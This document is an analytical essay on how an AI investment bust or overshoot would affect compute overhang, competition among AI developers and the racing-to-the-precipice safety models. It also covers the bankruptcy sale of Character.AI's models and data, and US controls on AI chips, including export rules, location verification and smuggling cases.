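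Lower rental prices would help criminals less than the size of the drop suggests. Running a downloaded model on an eight-chip server for a year costs about $140,000 at $2 per chip per hour and $35,000 at $0.50. A profitable fraud operation could probably pay either, and many crimes need a server for only a few hours. Owning servers instead of renting them might make more difference, because a cloud company can check its customers and cut off suspicious ones, but nobody has to approve what the owner of a second-hand server does with it.

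### The compute overhang argument

Some people fear that a stock of cheap chips would let AI capabilities jump. The idea goes back at least to Shulman and Sandberg's *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (2010), which Sandberg summarized in *Why early singularities are softer* (2010). If hardware holds AI back, the first human-level AI will need nearly all the computing power its makers can afford, leaving little to run more copies. If software is the obstacle, hardware will keep improving while researchers are stuck. When they succeed, they will have enough computing power to run many copies, or very fast ones, straight away.

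Sandberg thought that a sudden jump would be more dangerous because society would have little time to prepare. He mentioned deliberately slowing hardware improvements, though he doubted that anyone would want to. A bust would slow them somewhat without anyone choosing to, because chip makers would sell less and have less to invest.

By 2023, people were using the argument to support faster AI development. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that AGI arriving soon would probably lead to a more gradual takeoff (the period in which AI goes from roughly human abilities to far greater ones), partly because there would be less of a compute overhang. The AI researcher Nora Belrose used the same argument against a pause in *AI pause will likely backfire*. She assumed a pause would restrict software but not hardware, whose performance per dollar had doubled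 every 2.5 years. At that rate, the same money would buy 16 times as much computing power after ten years, and lifting the pause would let developers use it all at once.

Critics doubted that Altman took the argument seriously, because he later set out to build far more computing hardware. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make this point in *Isn’t it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?*, a supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They add that fast development doesn't remove the overhang. If training a model takes far more compute than running it, the training cluster can run many copies as soon as training ends.

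*Against "argument from overhang risk"* questions whether capabilities would quickly catch up after a pause. It argues that during the pause developers would buy fewer chips, chip makers would invest less, and fewer people would enter the field, and that each of these would take time to recover. One commenter replied that a three-year pause could span three generations of chips, each four times better than the last, so a dollar would then buy 64 times as much compute. Under the trend Belrose used, a dollar would buy only 2.3 times as much after three years.

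### How large a bust's overhang would be

A bust would leave a smaller overhang than a pause during a boom because it would also slow chip purchases. In the earlier example with three-year chips, installed compute still grew about 1.7-fold in the two years after spending halved. If the largest training runs stayed the same size for those two years and then returned to their old share of the world's chips, they would jump 1.7-fold, equal to about seven months of growth at the boom's rate. If spending instead stayed on trend during a two-year pause, they would jump 5.7-fold, making up the full two years of missed growth.

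The jump could be larger if surviving developers bought failed companies' clusters. A developer that used 10% of the world's AI compute before the bust and reached 20% this way would double its compute without anyone making a new chip. It might do this within months, faster than new chips and data centres could be built.

Customers would probably take up most of the idle chips if prices fell far enough. Suppose a bust leaves 30% of chips idle. If use is inversely proportional to rent, so that halving the rent doubles use, rents have to fall by 30%, from $2.74 to about $1.92, to bring every chip back into use. If halving the rent raises use by only about 40%, they have to fall by 51%, to about $1.34. Both prices are well above the cost of running a chip. Some demand was also unmet in mid-2026. Nishball and colleagues reported that startups struggled to rent large clusters on short contracts,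 and that some neoclouds wanted the full price in advance.

But developers can also train models on chips that have been serving customers. Inference demand makes a large cluster more expensive to assemble, but a company could still do it, especially if customers are on short contracts. A company that wanted to make a sudden leap would need enough money to outbid those customers, and a bust would leave fewer companies with that much.

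Algorithms could add a separate overhang, because the first large run after a bust could combine several years of better methods.

### Other technologies that stopped and restarted

In AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, Jeffrey Heninger searched several hundred graphs of technological progress for similar jumps, in which something outside a technology had paused it, its main input had kept improving, and progress had then caught up quickly. He found no good example.

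The closest case was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939 because of the Second World War and didn't properly resume until 1963, when a jet-powered car first broke the record. Records then rose very quickly for two years but didn't quite reach the old trend before progress stopped again. Optical cables did catch up with their old trend after a pause, but that pause was technical, because the next generation needed three changes to work together.

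In the LessWrong discussion of Heninger's survey, one commenter suggested warships as an example. Treaties limited the major navies between the world wars while aircraft kept improving. By the commenter's count, which gave small carriers less than full weight, the United States had about eight times as many aircraft carriers in 1945 as at the start of the war. Heninger replied that the available data on naval tonnage were unreliable and that a navy's size depends mostly on the international situation. Another commenter thought that a war with Japan would have led to a large carrier programme anyway.

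Heninger's explanation for the lack of examples applies well to a bust. Racing cars use almost none of the world's jet engines, so the engines kept improving even when nobody was setting records. But AI developers are among the main buyers of GPUs, so chip makers would slow down if they stopped buying. Heninger also expected a ban to drive away investors and skilled staff, who would take time to return, and a crash could do the same.

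A reader of AI Impacts objected that most technologies depend mainly on research into the technology, while AI may depend mainly on compute, which will keep getting cheaper. Heninger's cases would then be weaker evidence about AI. His survey also doesn't cover cases where companies had already built too much of an input. The telecom bust is closer in that respect, since it left cheap fibre that helped later internet companies over many years. But most chips left by an AI bust would be obsolete much sooner, so anyone hoping to use them for a leap in capabilities would have to act within a few years.

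## Which AI companies would survive, and would fewer be safer?

After a bust, fewer companies would compete to build advanced AI. The large cloud companies would almost certainly survive, but neoclouds with heavy debts might not. OpenAI and Anthropic could last for years but might have to stop training the largest models. Regulators would find a smaller field easier to inspect, but whether it would be safer depends a good deal on which companies drop out.

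### How long each kind of company could last

Hyperscalers have other businesses to support them. Global Data Center Hub's *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow* (2026) contrasts Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta, which pay for data centres out of operating cash, with neoclouds, which need outside funding. The contrast was less sharp in the third quarter of 2026, when three of the four hyperscalers had negative free cash flow, but a hyperscaler can eliminate that shortfall by building less.

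OpenAI has no such business to fall back on. Its annualized revenue (recent revenue scaled to a full year) was about $50 billion at the end of November, according to *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). That was roughly the same as two months earlier and about 20% below the company's internal expectations. OpenAI projects that it will use $45 billion of cash this year, and it is struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round. A source told Forlini that OpenAI has $130 billion on its balance sheet. If OpenAI can spend all of that, the money would last 2.9 years at the present rate, or 1.9 years if revenue halved and costs stayed the same.

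Anthropic is closer to covering its own costs. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $17 billion and an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million the quarter before. The loss included $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. It then raised $81 billion by selling shares to the public in November, according to *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026).

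Anthropic's main weakness is its compute contracts. In *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (2026), Tully counts $630 billion of compute deals in the company's filing for its share sale. Anthropic can't cancel $441 billion (70%) of them, which is almost twice the money it has available and 6.5 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Anthropic attributes its operating loss mainly to compute rented on short contracts, which currently costs much more than compute under long ones. Long contracts therefore save money while chips are scarce, but after a bust Anthropic would still be paying the agreed prices while rivals could rent similar chips for less.

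CoreWeave shows how exposed a neocloud can be even when demand is strong. It owed $46.9 billion at the end of September (Dina, 2026, *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now*). In the third quarter it paid $846 million in interest, about four times its operating income of $207 million. It has contracts for $132.5 billion of future revenue, but that revenue depends on its customers being able to pay. CoreWeave expects to pay 7–7.5% on a new loan tied to customer contracts, about half the yield on its junk bonds, apparently because lenders trust its customers more than CoreWeave itself. Its shares fell 12% on the day of the news about OpenAI's revenue, although a Senate hearing on Nvidia was also depressing AI stocks.

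Many start-ups would run out of money sooner because they depend on frequent new investment. Chatham House's *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025) predicts that consumer start-ups would shrink as investors demanded a clearer path to profit, and that surviving US companies would raise prices and seek more defence contracts. Cheaper Chinese models would then gain customers abroad. This scenario assumed that language models had stopped improving, which they hadn't, but a purely financial bust could have similar effects. The United States might end up with fewer developers while the number elsewhere stayed the same or grew.

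### How companies leave the race

A company can stop competing at the frontier in several ways:

- It can fail, and creditors then sell what it owns.
- A richer company can buy it. US competition authorities may accept a merger they would normally oppose if the company being bought would otherwise fail and has looked for a less harmful buyer.
- A rival can hire its most important people and leave the company behind. Microsoft did this in 2024 with Inflection, a developer of chatbots.
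- It can give up training leading models and build products on other developers' models, which costs far less.

In August 2024, Google hired the founders of Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, and paid to license its technology. Character.AI said it would rely more on other companies' models. It filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and found a buyer in December.

Each route has different consequences for safety. When a rival hires away a team, the old company may keep serving customers with models that few of its remaining staff understand. An acquisition can keep a safety team together, but under managers who did not make the original company's promises. A developer that pulls back from training no longer adds to the race, but its safety researchers may lose access to the newest models.

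### A model of racing teams

Competition can push developers to take risks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that companies investing heavily in reducing risk may fall behind those that put speed first. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of this problem.

In their model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI.

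1. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ.
2. It chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
3. Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins.
4. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. If e = 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

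When μ is large, skill matters more than cutting corners, because dropping all precautions can add at most one point to a team's score. The researchers then looked for a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own level of safety.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing to an equally safe rival is worth s × e, so the gain is ε × s × e/μ. The cost is a greater risk of disaster if the team wins, which it does with probability 1/n, so the cost is ε/n. Setting the two equal gives:

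s = μ/(e × n), up to a maximum of 1

Adding teams reduces safety because each team is less likely to be the one that causes the disaster. The researchers also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. The table uses their formulas with e = 1.

| What each team knows | Importance of skill (μ) | Risk with 2 teams | Risk with 3 teams | Risk with 5 teams |
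| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 2 | 0% | 33% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 2 | 33% | 50% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 2 | 42% | 53% | 67% |
| Nothing | 10 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Its own capability | 10 | 1.3% | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| Everyone's capability | 10 | 9.7% | 14% | 22% |

Fewer teams usually means less risk, and Armstrong and his co-authors recommend encouraging groups to merge. But more teams can mean less risk when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams cut corners on safety, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

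These percentages follow from the assumptions and aren't estimates of any real danger. The columns also compare races that start with different numbers of teams, whereas a bust would remove particular companies from a race already under way.

### Which company drops out

When every team's capability is public, the leader's safety in this model is the capability gap between the top two teams divided by e. Suppose five teams have capabilities of 1.8, 1.5, 1.1, 0.6 and 0.2, and e = 1. The gap is 0.3, so the leader's safety is 0.3 and the risk of disaster is 70%.

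- If the three weakest teams fail, the gap is still 0.3 and the risk is still 70%.
- If the second team gives up, the gap grows to 0.7 and the risk falls to 30%.
- If the leader fails, the next two teams are 0.4 apart and the risk is 60%.

A bust that closed a dozen struggling start-ups might therefore do little for safety, while a merger between the two leading developers could do much more. Financial and technical strength don't always go together. OpenAI, for example, has far better models than most hyperscalers but needs outside money to keep training them.

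A company that falls behind may also become more reckless. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game in which people chose between safe and unsafe development over at least five rounds. Players who fell behind tended to choose the unsafe option. But in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a theoretical study of rival states, a laggard that isn't very capable, or is only moderately hostile to the leader, doesn't use a risky technology until it catches up. A developer with good models and little cash would be more worrying.

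### When a small lead decides the race

In Armstrong and his co-authors' model, the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck. They modelled two states, each with a performance k equal to its capability minus its safety:

Probability that state 1 wins = e^(m × k₁) ÷ (e^(m × k₁) + e^(m × k₂))

Here e is about 2.718, and m measures how decisive a lead is. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning if m is 1, 65% if m is 6, and 99% if m is 50. A higher m usually makes the race more dangerous, because cutting corners is then more likely to change who wins.

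A bust could give the remaining AI companies more reason to rush, even though they would have fewer rivals. During a boom, investors may fund the second- and third-best developers for years. If money became scarce and investors backed only the leader, a lead of a few months might determine which company survived.

Armstrong and his co-authors also found that knowing more about capabilities generally increases the danger, but in the later model, Emery-Xu and his co-authors found that public information is safer than private information unless the race is highly decisive. In the case they plotted, private information became safer at m = 6. Public information leads competitors to compete less when they are far apart, but to cut safety drastically when they are close.

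Secrecy can start races too. In the late 1950s, Soviet leaders exaggerated their stock of long-range missiles, and the US Air Force believed it was far behind. The United States quickly built up its own missiles. By 1961, when it discovered the mistake, the United States had 40 long-range missiles and the Soviet Union had four.

AI developers see only part of what their rivals can do. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models this by letting firms observe each other's internal capabilities only after a delay, when those capabilities reach the market. Consolidation could leave the surviving firms knowing less about each other if they released fewer models, or more if regulators inspected them all and published the results.

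In one version of the later model, accidents at the losing state also count. This fits AI better, since every developer tests risky models during development. Each state receives only part of the benefit of its own caution. If neither state knows its capability, both contribute equally to overall safety, and enmity is 0.9, each chooses 55% as much safety as it would if only the winner's accidents counted. This assumes neither was already fully safe. The result supports having fewer developers, but the model always has two competitors, so it can't show how much removing each developer would help.

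### Two developers can still race

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) separates two reasons that developers race. Each bears only its share of the danger it creates, and each wants to win the commercial prize. Gan models the period from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three racing developers get through this period in 18 months. A common rule would lengthen it to 69 months and reduce the assumed risk of catastrophe from 75% to 4.1%.

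These numbers illustrate a mechanism and aren't a forecast, because Gan chose the model's sensitivity to competition to make the racing developers behave as assumed. In his model, adding developers makes each one race harder if the industry's total hazard at a given research share stays the same. If every developer adds a fixed amount of hazard, each may slow down as more join, but total risk still rises in the cases he calculated.

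In the main case of Gan's model, the prize explains most of the racing. A bust that cut the number of developers from five to two would leave the prize in place, and the two might still race much faster than they would under a common rule. A single developer would have no rival, but it would still not be cautious enough from the public's point of view, because developers in the model count their own losses and ignore everyone else's.

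### Easier to inspect, harder to replace

Consolidation has practical advantages that these models leave out. Going from five developers to three would cut the number of pairs of rivals who need to trust each other from ten to three, and voluntary agreements on the pace of development would be easier to negotiate. Inspectors would also have less to cover. METR spent eleven weeks assessing AI research at Anthropic. At that rate, one team would need more than a year to examine five companies and about eight months to examine three.

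But a regulator that oversees only two companies may depend on them for expertise and hesitate to punish either. Governments and businesses that rely on a single model can't easily switch it off when someone finds a serious flaw. If every customer uses the same model, the flaw affects them all at once.

Rivals also check each other. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested some of each other's models and published the results. A monopolist would have no equally well-equipped competitor to test its models, and customers who wanted a safer product would have no other company to buy from. Researchers who disagreed with its safety decisions would have fewer places to work. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, but after a bust a similar group might be unable to raise enough money.

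Who controls the surviving companies would also matter more. One group's bad judgment does limited damage when there are many developers, but if one company led the field by a wide margin, a handful of people could make decisions that affected everyone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that Anthropic's founders will largely control the company indefinitely through a special share. Together with employees, they can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep the company to its public mission.

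Going from many developers to a few is probably good for safety if regulators use the opportunity to inspect them and set common rules. The case for going from a few to one is much weaker, because outsiders would lose their main points of comparison and most of their bargaining power.

### What happened to Character.AI's models and data

A failing AI company's models can survive it, because their parameters, also called weights, are property that creditors can sell. Such a sale can happen quickly. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, and held an auction on December 1, 50 days later. Its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) says it wanted to sell its assets "free and clear" of other parties' claims as far as the law allows. Bids were due on November 24, which left a week to examine the bidders before the auction.

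On November 14, Character.AI proposed Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, formed the day before with an undisclosed backer, as the opening bidder for its app and user data, at $10 million. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* that the judge approved this only on condition that Character.AI name the backer. It was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

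Smirks and Pangs won Character.ai's bankruptcy auction with a bid of more than $32 million in cash and other value (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). The $24.7 million in cash covered the platform, the models and 21 million accounts, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). That is little more than a dollar per account. Disney agreed to pay $20 million for certain legal claims and a permanent, non-exclusive licence to some of Character.ai's intellectual property. Both deals still need the court's approval at a hearing due on December 7 and 8.

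Most of the objections to the sale were about user data. Forty-two state attorneys general tried to block the sale, and they counted 2.1 million minors' accounts among Character.AI's US users. The company says it will transfer users' information to the buyer so that they can keep their accounts and chats, but that it won't transfer any accounts or data belonging to users under 18. It can keep that promise only if it knows which users are under 18.

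US bankruptcy law requires a court to get advice from a privacy ombudsman before approving a sale of personal data that would break a company's privacy policy. Character.AI argued that its policy already allowed the transfer. The judge encouraged the company to consider an ombudsman but didn't require one, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026). The law has no equivalent procedure for dangerous models.

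Jones (2026), in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, argues that Character.AI may have had no legal right to some of the data used to train its models, and that the court should settle this before anyone buys them. Excluding private conversations from the sale doesn't remove what a model has already learned from them.

Safety promises are harder to transfer than models. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, found that the 48-page standard contract for bidders offered the assets "as-is" and included none of nine conditions that states had requested. According to the company's announcement, Smirks and Pangs is "committed to maintaining" existing safety and privacy standards. Users can do little to enforce that commitment unless the court order or the final contract repeats it.

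The bankruptcy of a frontier developer would raise more serious problems. The developer's voluntary limits on dangerous models would not automatically bind whoever bought the weights, although laws that apply to every developer would. Security staff might leave while bidders were examining the company's systems. Weights are much easier to copy than chips, so creditors could earn more by licensing them to several buyers, but every copy would need protection. Export controls and reviews of foreign investment could exclude some buyers, but regulators would have little time to plan if the sale moved as fast as Character.AI's. Regulators could prepare by requiring developers to agree in advance on who may receive the weights and which safety duties the recipients must take on.

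### Would an overshoot also leave fewer developers?

Rising costs could reduce the number of competing developers during a boom. Suppose a developer spends $10 billion a year on research compute, the leaders' research compute grows fourfold a year, and compute per dollar improves 1.4-fold a year. To keep up, the developer must increase its spending about 2.9-fold a year (4 ÷ 1.4), reaching $82 billion a year after two years. If an overshoot raises the leaders' growth to sixfold, it must reach $184 billion a year in the same time, nearly as much as Google plans to spend on all its infrastructure in 2026.

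*The Headless Firm* (2026) suggests that economies of scale in training may let a few model developers and cloud companies take most of the market, even as AI enables many small companies to build on their services. The companies that survive at the frontier would be hyperscalers and developers with very large revenues or wealthy backers.

An overshoot also gives more companies the money to compete. In late 2026, Google's new Neon model was gaining market share and Amazon released its first open model, Ergo, even as OpenAI's revenue stopped growing. Google and Amazon are both hyperscalers, so they add competition without making it easier for new companies to enter.

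An overshoot would therefore probably concentrate the largest training runs in fewer companies, although others could still follow a year or two behind as algorithms improved. If the overshoot ended in a bust, the companies that had borrowed or signed contracts to keep up would be the next to drop out.

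## How would spending changes affect controls on AI chips and data centres?

A bust would weaken most controls on AI chips, because many chips would change hands and their sellers would badly need the money. An overshoot would make the largest data centres easier to find, but regulators would have many more chips and medium-sized sites to track. A shortfall would probably change the least. These predictions are based on incentives, because governments have only run these controls while AI spending was rising.

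### Why governments can control compute

Compute governance means rules that work through chips and data centres. Sastry and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, give four properties that make compute easier to control than data or algorithms, which people can copy at almost no cost:

- Compute is detectable. A large training run needs thousands of specialized chips, usually in one place, and a lot of electricity.
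- It is excludable. Chips are physical objects, so a manufacturer can refuse to sell them and a cloud company can refuse to rent them out.
- It is quantifiable. Officials can count chips and calculate from their specifications how much work they could do.
- Its supply chain is concentrated. A handful of companies design the leading chips, TSMC in Taiwan makes most of them, and one Dutch company, ASML, builds the most advanced machines that TSMC needs.

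During a boom, most new AI chips go to a few well-known companies with enormous data centres, but after a bust they might pass to lenders, liquidators and second-hand dealers.

### Export controls

US export controls require American companies to get a licence to sell advanced AI chips to China. The government still approves some sales of Nvidia's H200, but Congress wants stricter limits. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that congressional leaders have agreed to attach three chip bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. One of them, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months. None of the three bills had become law by December 4, 2026.

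Chinese developers can also rent chips abroad. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records Senator Tim Scott complaining about reports that these developers use American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on November 19. Exporters now need a licence if they know an overseas data centre will use the chips to provide a significant volume of compute to companies from China or other countries under a US arms embargo. They also need one to send any advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer or its parent company is headquartered in the United States.

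"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). One can convert that into chips:

1. A chip's total processing performance is its speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on.
2. An H100 does about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores 990 × 16, or about 15,800.
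3. The limit is therefore 12,000,000 ÷ 15,800, or about 760 H100s.

At the useful speed assumed in earlier examples, 760 H100s would need more than ten years to finish a training run of 10^26 FLOP. This limit is low enough to stop a Chinese developer from training a leading model at one compliant site. The limit applies to each data centre, or each group of data centres working as one system, so a developer could still try to rent 700 chips from each of 46 unconnected providers. Training a single large model that way would be very hard without fast links between the sites, though serving customers or running many small experiments would be much easier.

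### Cluster reports and customer checks

A US executive order of October 2023 required companies to tell the government the location and computing power of any cluster that exceeded 10^20 operations a second, had a fast internal network and was in a single data centre. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

The order's limit was high, equivalent to about 100,000 H100s doing 16-bit arithmetic or half as many doing 8-bit. A training run of 10^26 FLOP takes only about 32,000 H100s for 90 days, so a cluster large enough for the run could have stayed off the government's list, although the company would have had to report the run under another part of the order.

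The same order called for cloud companies to report foreign customers who rented enough compute for a very large training run. Such know-your-customer requirements now come mainly from the November export rule. Under that rule, data centres, foreign chip factories and exporters must find out whether anyone in China or a few other restricted countries owns or controls their customers. A cloud company doesn't have to ask whether a customer from elsewhere is training something dangerous. The rule also seems not to cover chips that a company installs in the United States, because it works through exports.

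### Location checks and inspections

Smuggling is already a large problem. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. The estimate is very uncertain because investigators have exposed only a little over ten schemes, and researchers have to guess how many they missed. In October 2026, US authorities arrested a California businessman over servers worth more than $300 million (Department of Justice, *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million*, 2026). In August, Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people over a scheme involving 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips, and called an Nvidia manager its "central figure" (China Economic Review, *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China*, 2026).

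Location verification is meant to help investigators notice when a chip has gone missing. Jacob Feldgoise, whom Tavenner interviewed, and his colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology compared five kinds of checks. They judged only physical inspections and ping-based verification good enough to rely on.

In ping-based verification, a trusted server sends the chip a signal and times the reply. The signal can't travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the round trip was at most 3,000 kilometres, so the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres from the server. A smuggler can delay a reply but can't speed it up, so a chip in Beijing can't appear to be in Singapore unless somebody has copied the secret key that identifies it. Feldgoise and his colleagues simulated more than 10 million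 scenarios, and pings found at least as many diverted chips per dollar as inspections in every one. They would still use inspections to follow up suspicious results.

The Chip Security Act, another of the three bills, would require checks like these for exported chips. In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him that tracking was feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia has not put this in writing, but it has introduced its own system, Fleet Intelligence, to help detect smuggling. In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang told senators that no company could stop smuggling alone.

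In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who has no legal training, reviews the version of the bill that a House committee passed in March. The government would have up to a year to require a security mechanism, so if the bill became law in December 2026, the requirement might not take effect until December 2027. Stronger mechanisms could take about four years. The mechanism could be periodic on-site audits, but Rehman objects that predictable audits give the owner time to move things. The bill would also allow, but not require, the Commerce Department to record the location and user of every exported chip, which would amount to a registry.

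Her worry about audits looks justified. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) describes allegations that a buyer showed inspectors dummy servers after sending the real ones to China. Prosecutors also say a recording shows a Taiwanese broker and others using a hair dryer to swap serial-number stickers the day before an official inspection. The broker has pleaded guilty to four charges, but other defendants haven't, and most of the allegations haven't been tested in court.

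### The controls under each spending path

| Control | Legal state in early December 2026 | Shortfall | Bust | Overshoot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Export controls | In force, with stricter bills pending | Little change | Weaker, as resale and lobbying increase | Cheaper for sellers to obey, but more chips to smuggle |
| Reports of large clusters | The 2023 US duty has ended | Still useful if the size limit comes down | Weaker, as clusters split up or change owners | Good for the largest sites, poor for the rest |
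| Customer checks by cloud companies | Required abroad for customers from restricted countries | Depends on whether chips are still scarce | Much weaker, as refusing a customer costs more | Stronger while data centres are full |
| Location verification | Pending in Congress | Easier, with fewer new chips | Harder to interpret, as many chips are idle | More valuable, as it costs little per chip |
| Inspections | US officials check some foreign buyers | Inspectors can keep up more easily | Weaker, with more owners and more movement | Large sites are manageable, smaller ones too numerous |

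The effect of a spending shortfall depends on its cause. If a lack of power connections holds back construction, chips stay scarce and cloud companies have room to be strict. If customers are losing interest, the problems that a bust brings would be starting, even though the spending figures would look the same.

### Why a bust weakens the controls

When chips are sold out, sellers lose little revenue by obeying the rules. Nvidia can sell chips barred from China to other buyers, and a cloud company that refuses a suspicious customer soon finds another. After a bust, there may be no other customer, so obeying the rules could mean losing the sale.

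Suppose a neocloud has 5,000 idle H100s and a questionable customer offers to rent them all at $1.34 per chip-hour, a rent from the earlier example of an oversupplied market. Electricity costs $0.11 per chip-hour, so refusing would cost the company $1.23 per chip-hour, or about $54 million a year. A company about to miss a loan payment might not check carefully who owns the customer.

Chip makers would have a similar reason to seek looser export rules. *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026) reports that the two companies were already lobbying the White House in September 2026 to remove or soften the chip provisions in the defence bill. Demand elsewhere was strong at the time. If they had large stocks of unsold chips, they could also argue that the controls were causing American job losses.

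A bust would also lead to more resales of chips. Feldgoise points out that each sale is an opportunity for smuggling, and that a new chip may already pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches a user. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026), citing a CBS News investigation, reports that some American companies with Chinese owners have already leased or sold advanced chips to other companies in Southeast Asia.

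The November rule covers resale and other later transfers, as well as changes of use, even if the current holder of the chips had no part in the original export. A bank that repossessed a large cluster in Malaysia would need a licence before renting it to a Chinese developer. Officials could enforce this only if they knew the bank had the cluster.

Lower prices would also let smugglers buy more chips with the same money. If a chip and its share of a server cost $40,000, $300 million buys servers with about 7,500 chips. At $10,000, it would buy 30,000 chips, nearly enough to finish a training run of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. Smuggling might also become more profitable. Suppose a chip costs $30,000 on the open market and $45,000 in China, and a bust lowers these prices to $10,000 and $30,000. The smuggler's gross profit would rise from 50% of the purchase price to 200%. It would rise less, or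 even fall, if the bust hit Chinese AI companies just as hard.

Location checks would produce more false alarms in a bust, because chips that are switched off or packed for sale don't respond to a ping. Thousands of chips might be off simply because they have no customers, so an unresponsive chip would be less suspicious than in a boom, when leaving it idle means giving up good money. Investigators would have to visit the chips or wait. The Chip Security Act would cover resale abroad, but it might take effect too late, since many chips could be resold in a 2027 bust before the deadline for adding a location-checking mechanism.

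Chips sold in small lots are harder to track, but two things would partly offset this. The chips are useless for a large training run until someone reassembles them into a cluster. Repossession would also briefly leave many chips with fairly few lenders, and a government with a registry ready could require those lenders to record every buyer. Reconstructing the sales a year later would be much harder.

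### Why an overshoot makes large sites easier to see and small ones harder to ignore

Very large data centres are difficult to hide. A cluster of 480,000 H100s needs about 670 megawatts, using the earlier assumption of 1.4 kilowatts for each chip and its equipment. Its owner has to negotiate with a power company, apply for permits and build cooling equipment that satellites can photograph. If an overshoot put most new chips into such sites, regulators could find the largest training clusters without relying on mechanisms built into the chips.

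But the number of smaller clusters would grow as well. If smugglers take a constant share of chips, doubling production would raise the number smuggled over two years from 450,000 to 900,000. An inspection agency with the same staff would visit half as large a share of sites. Pings scale better because a server can check a million chips almost as easily as a thousand, though people would still have to investigate the alarms.

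Cloud companies would find it easier to refuse customers while their data centres were full. Developers in the United States might also support export controls more strongly, since they couldn't buy the chips that went abroad.

A long overshoot could make the chip supply chain less concentrated. High prices encourage more companies to design their own AI chips, so any tracking method would have to work for chips other than Nvidia's. China would also have more reason to make its own. Sastry and colleagues describe a common objection that export controls encourage this too, although other observers reply that China was seeking independence long before the controls began. A chip that China designs, makes and uses at home is outside all the American controls in the table.

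### Do the controls still work if dangerous models need fewer chips?

Several of these controls are based on the assumption that only very large clusters can produce the most capable models. Cluster reporting depends on it completely. Customer checks that apply only to orders above a certain size also depend on it, because a customer willing to wait can avoid them by splitting a large purchase into smaller orders.

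Export controls and location verification apply to individual chips, whatever the size of the cluster. But some chips always get past them, and this matters more when fewer chips are needed to train a dangerous model. If the 450,000 smuggled chips were all equivalent to H100s, they could form 14 clusters of 32,000. That would be a much more serious failure if 32,000 chips can train a dangerous model than if it takes half a million.

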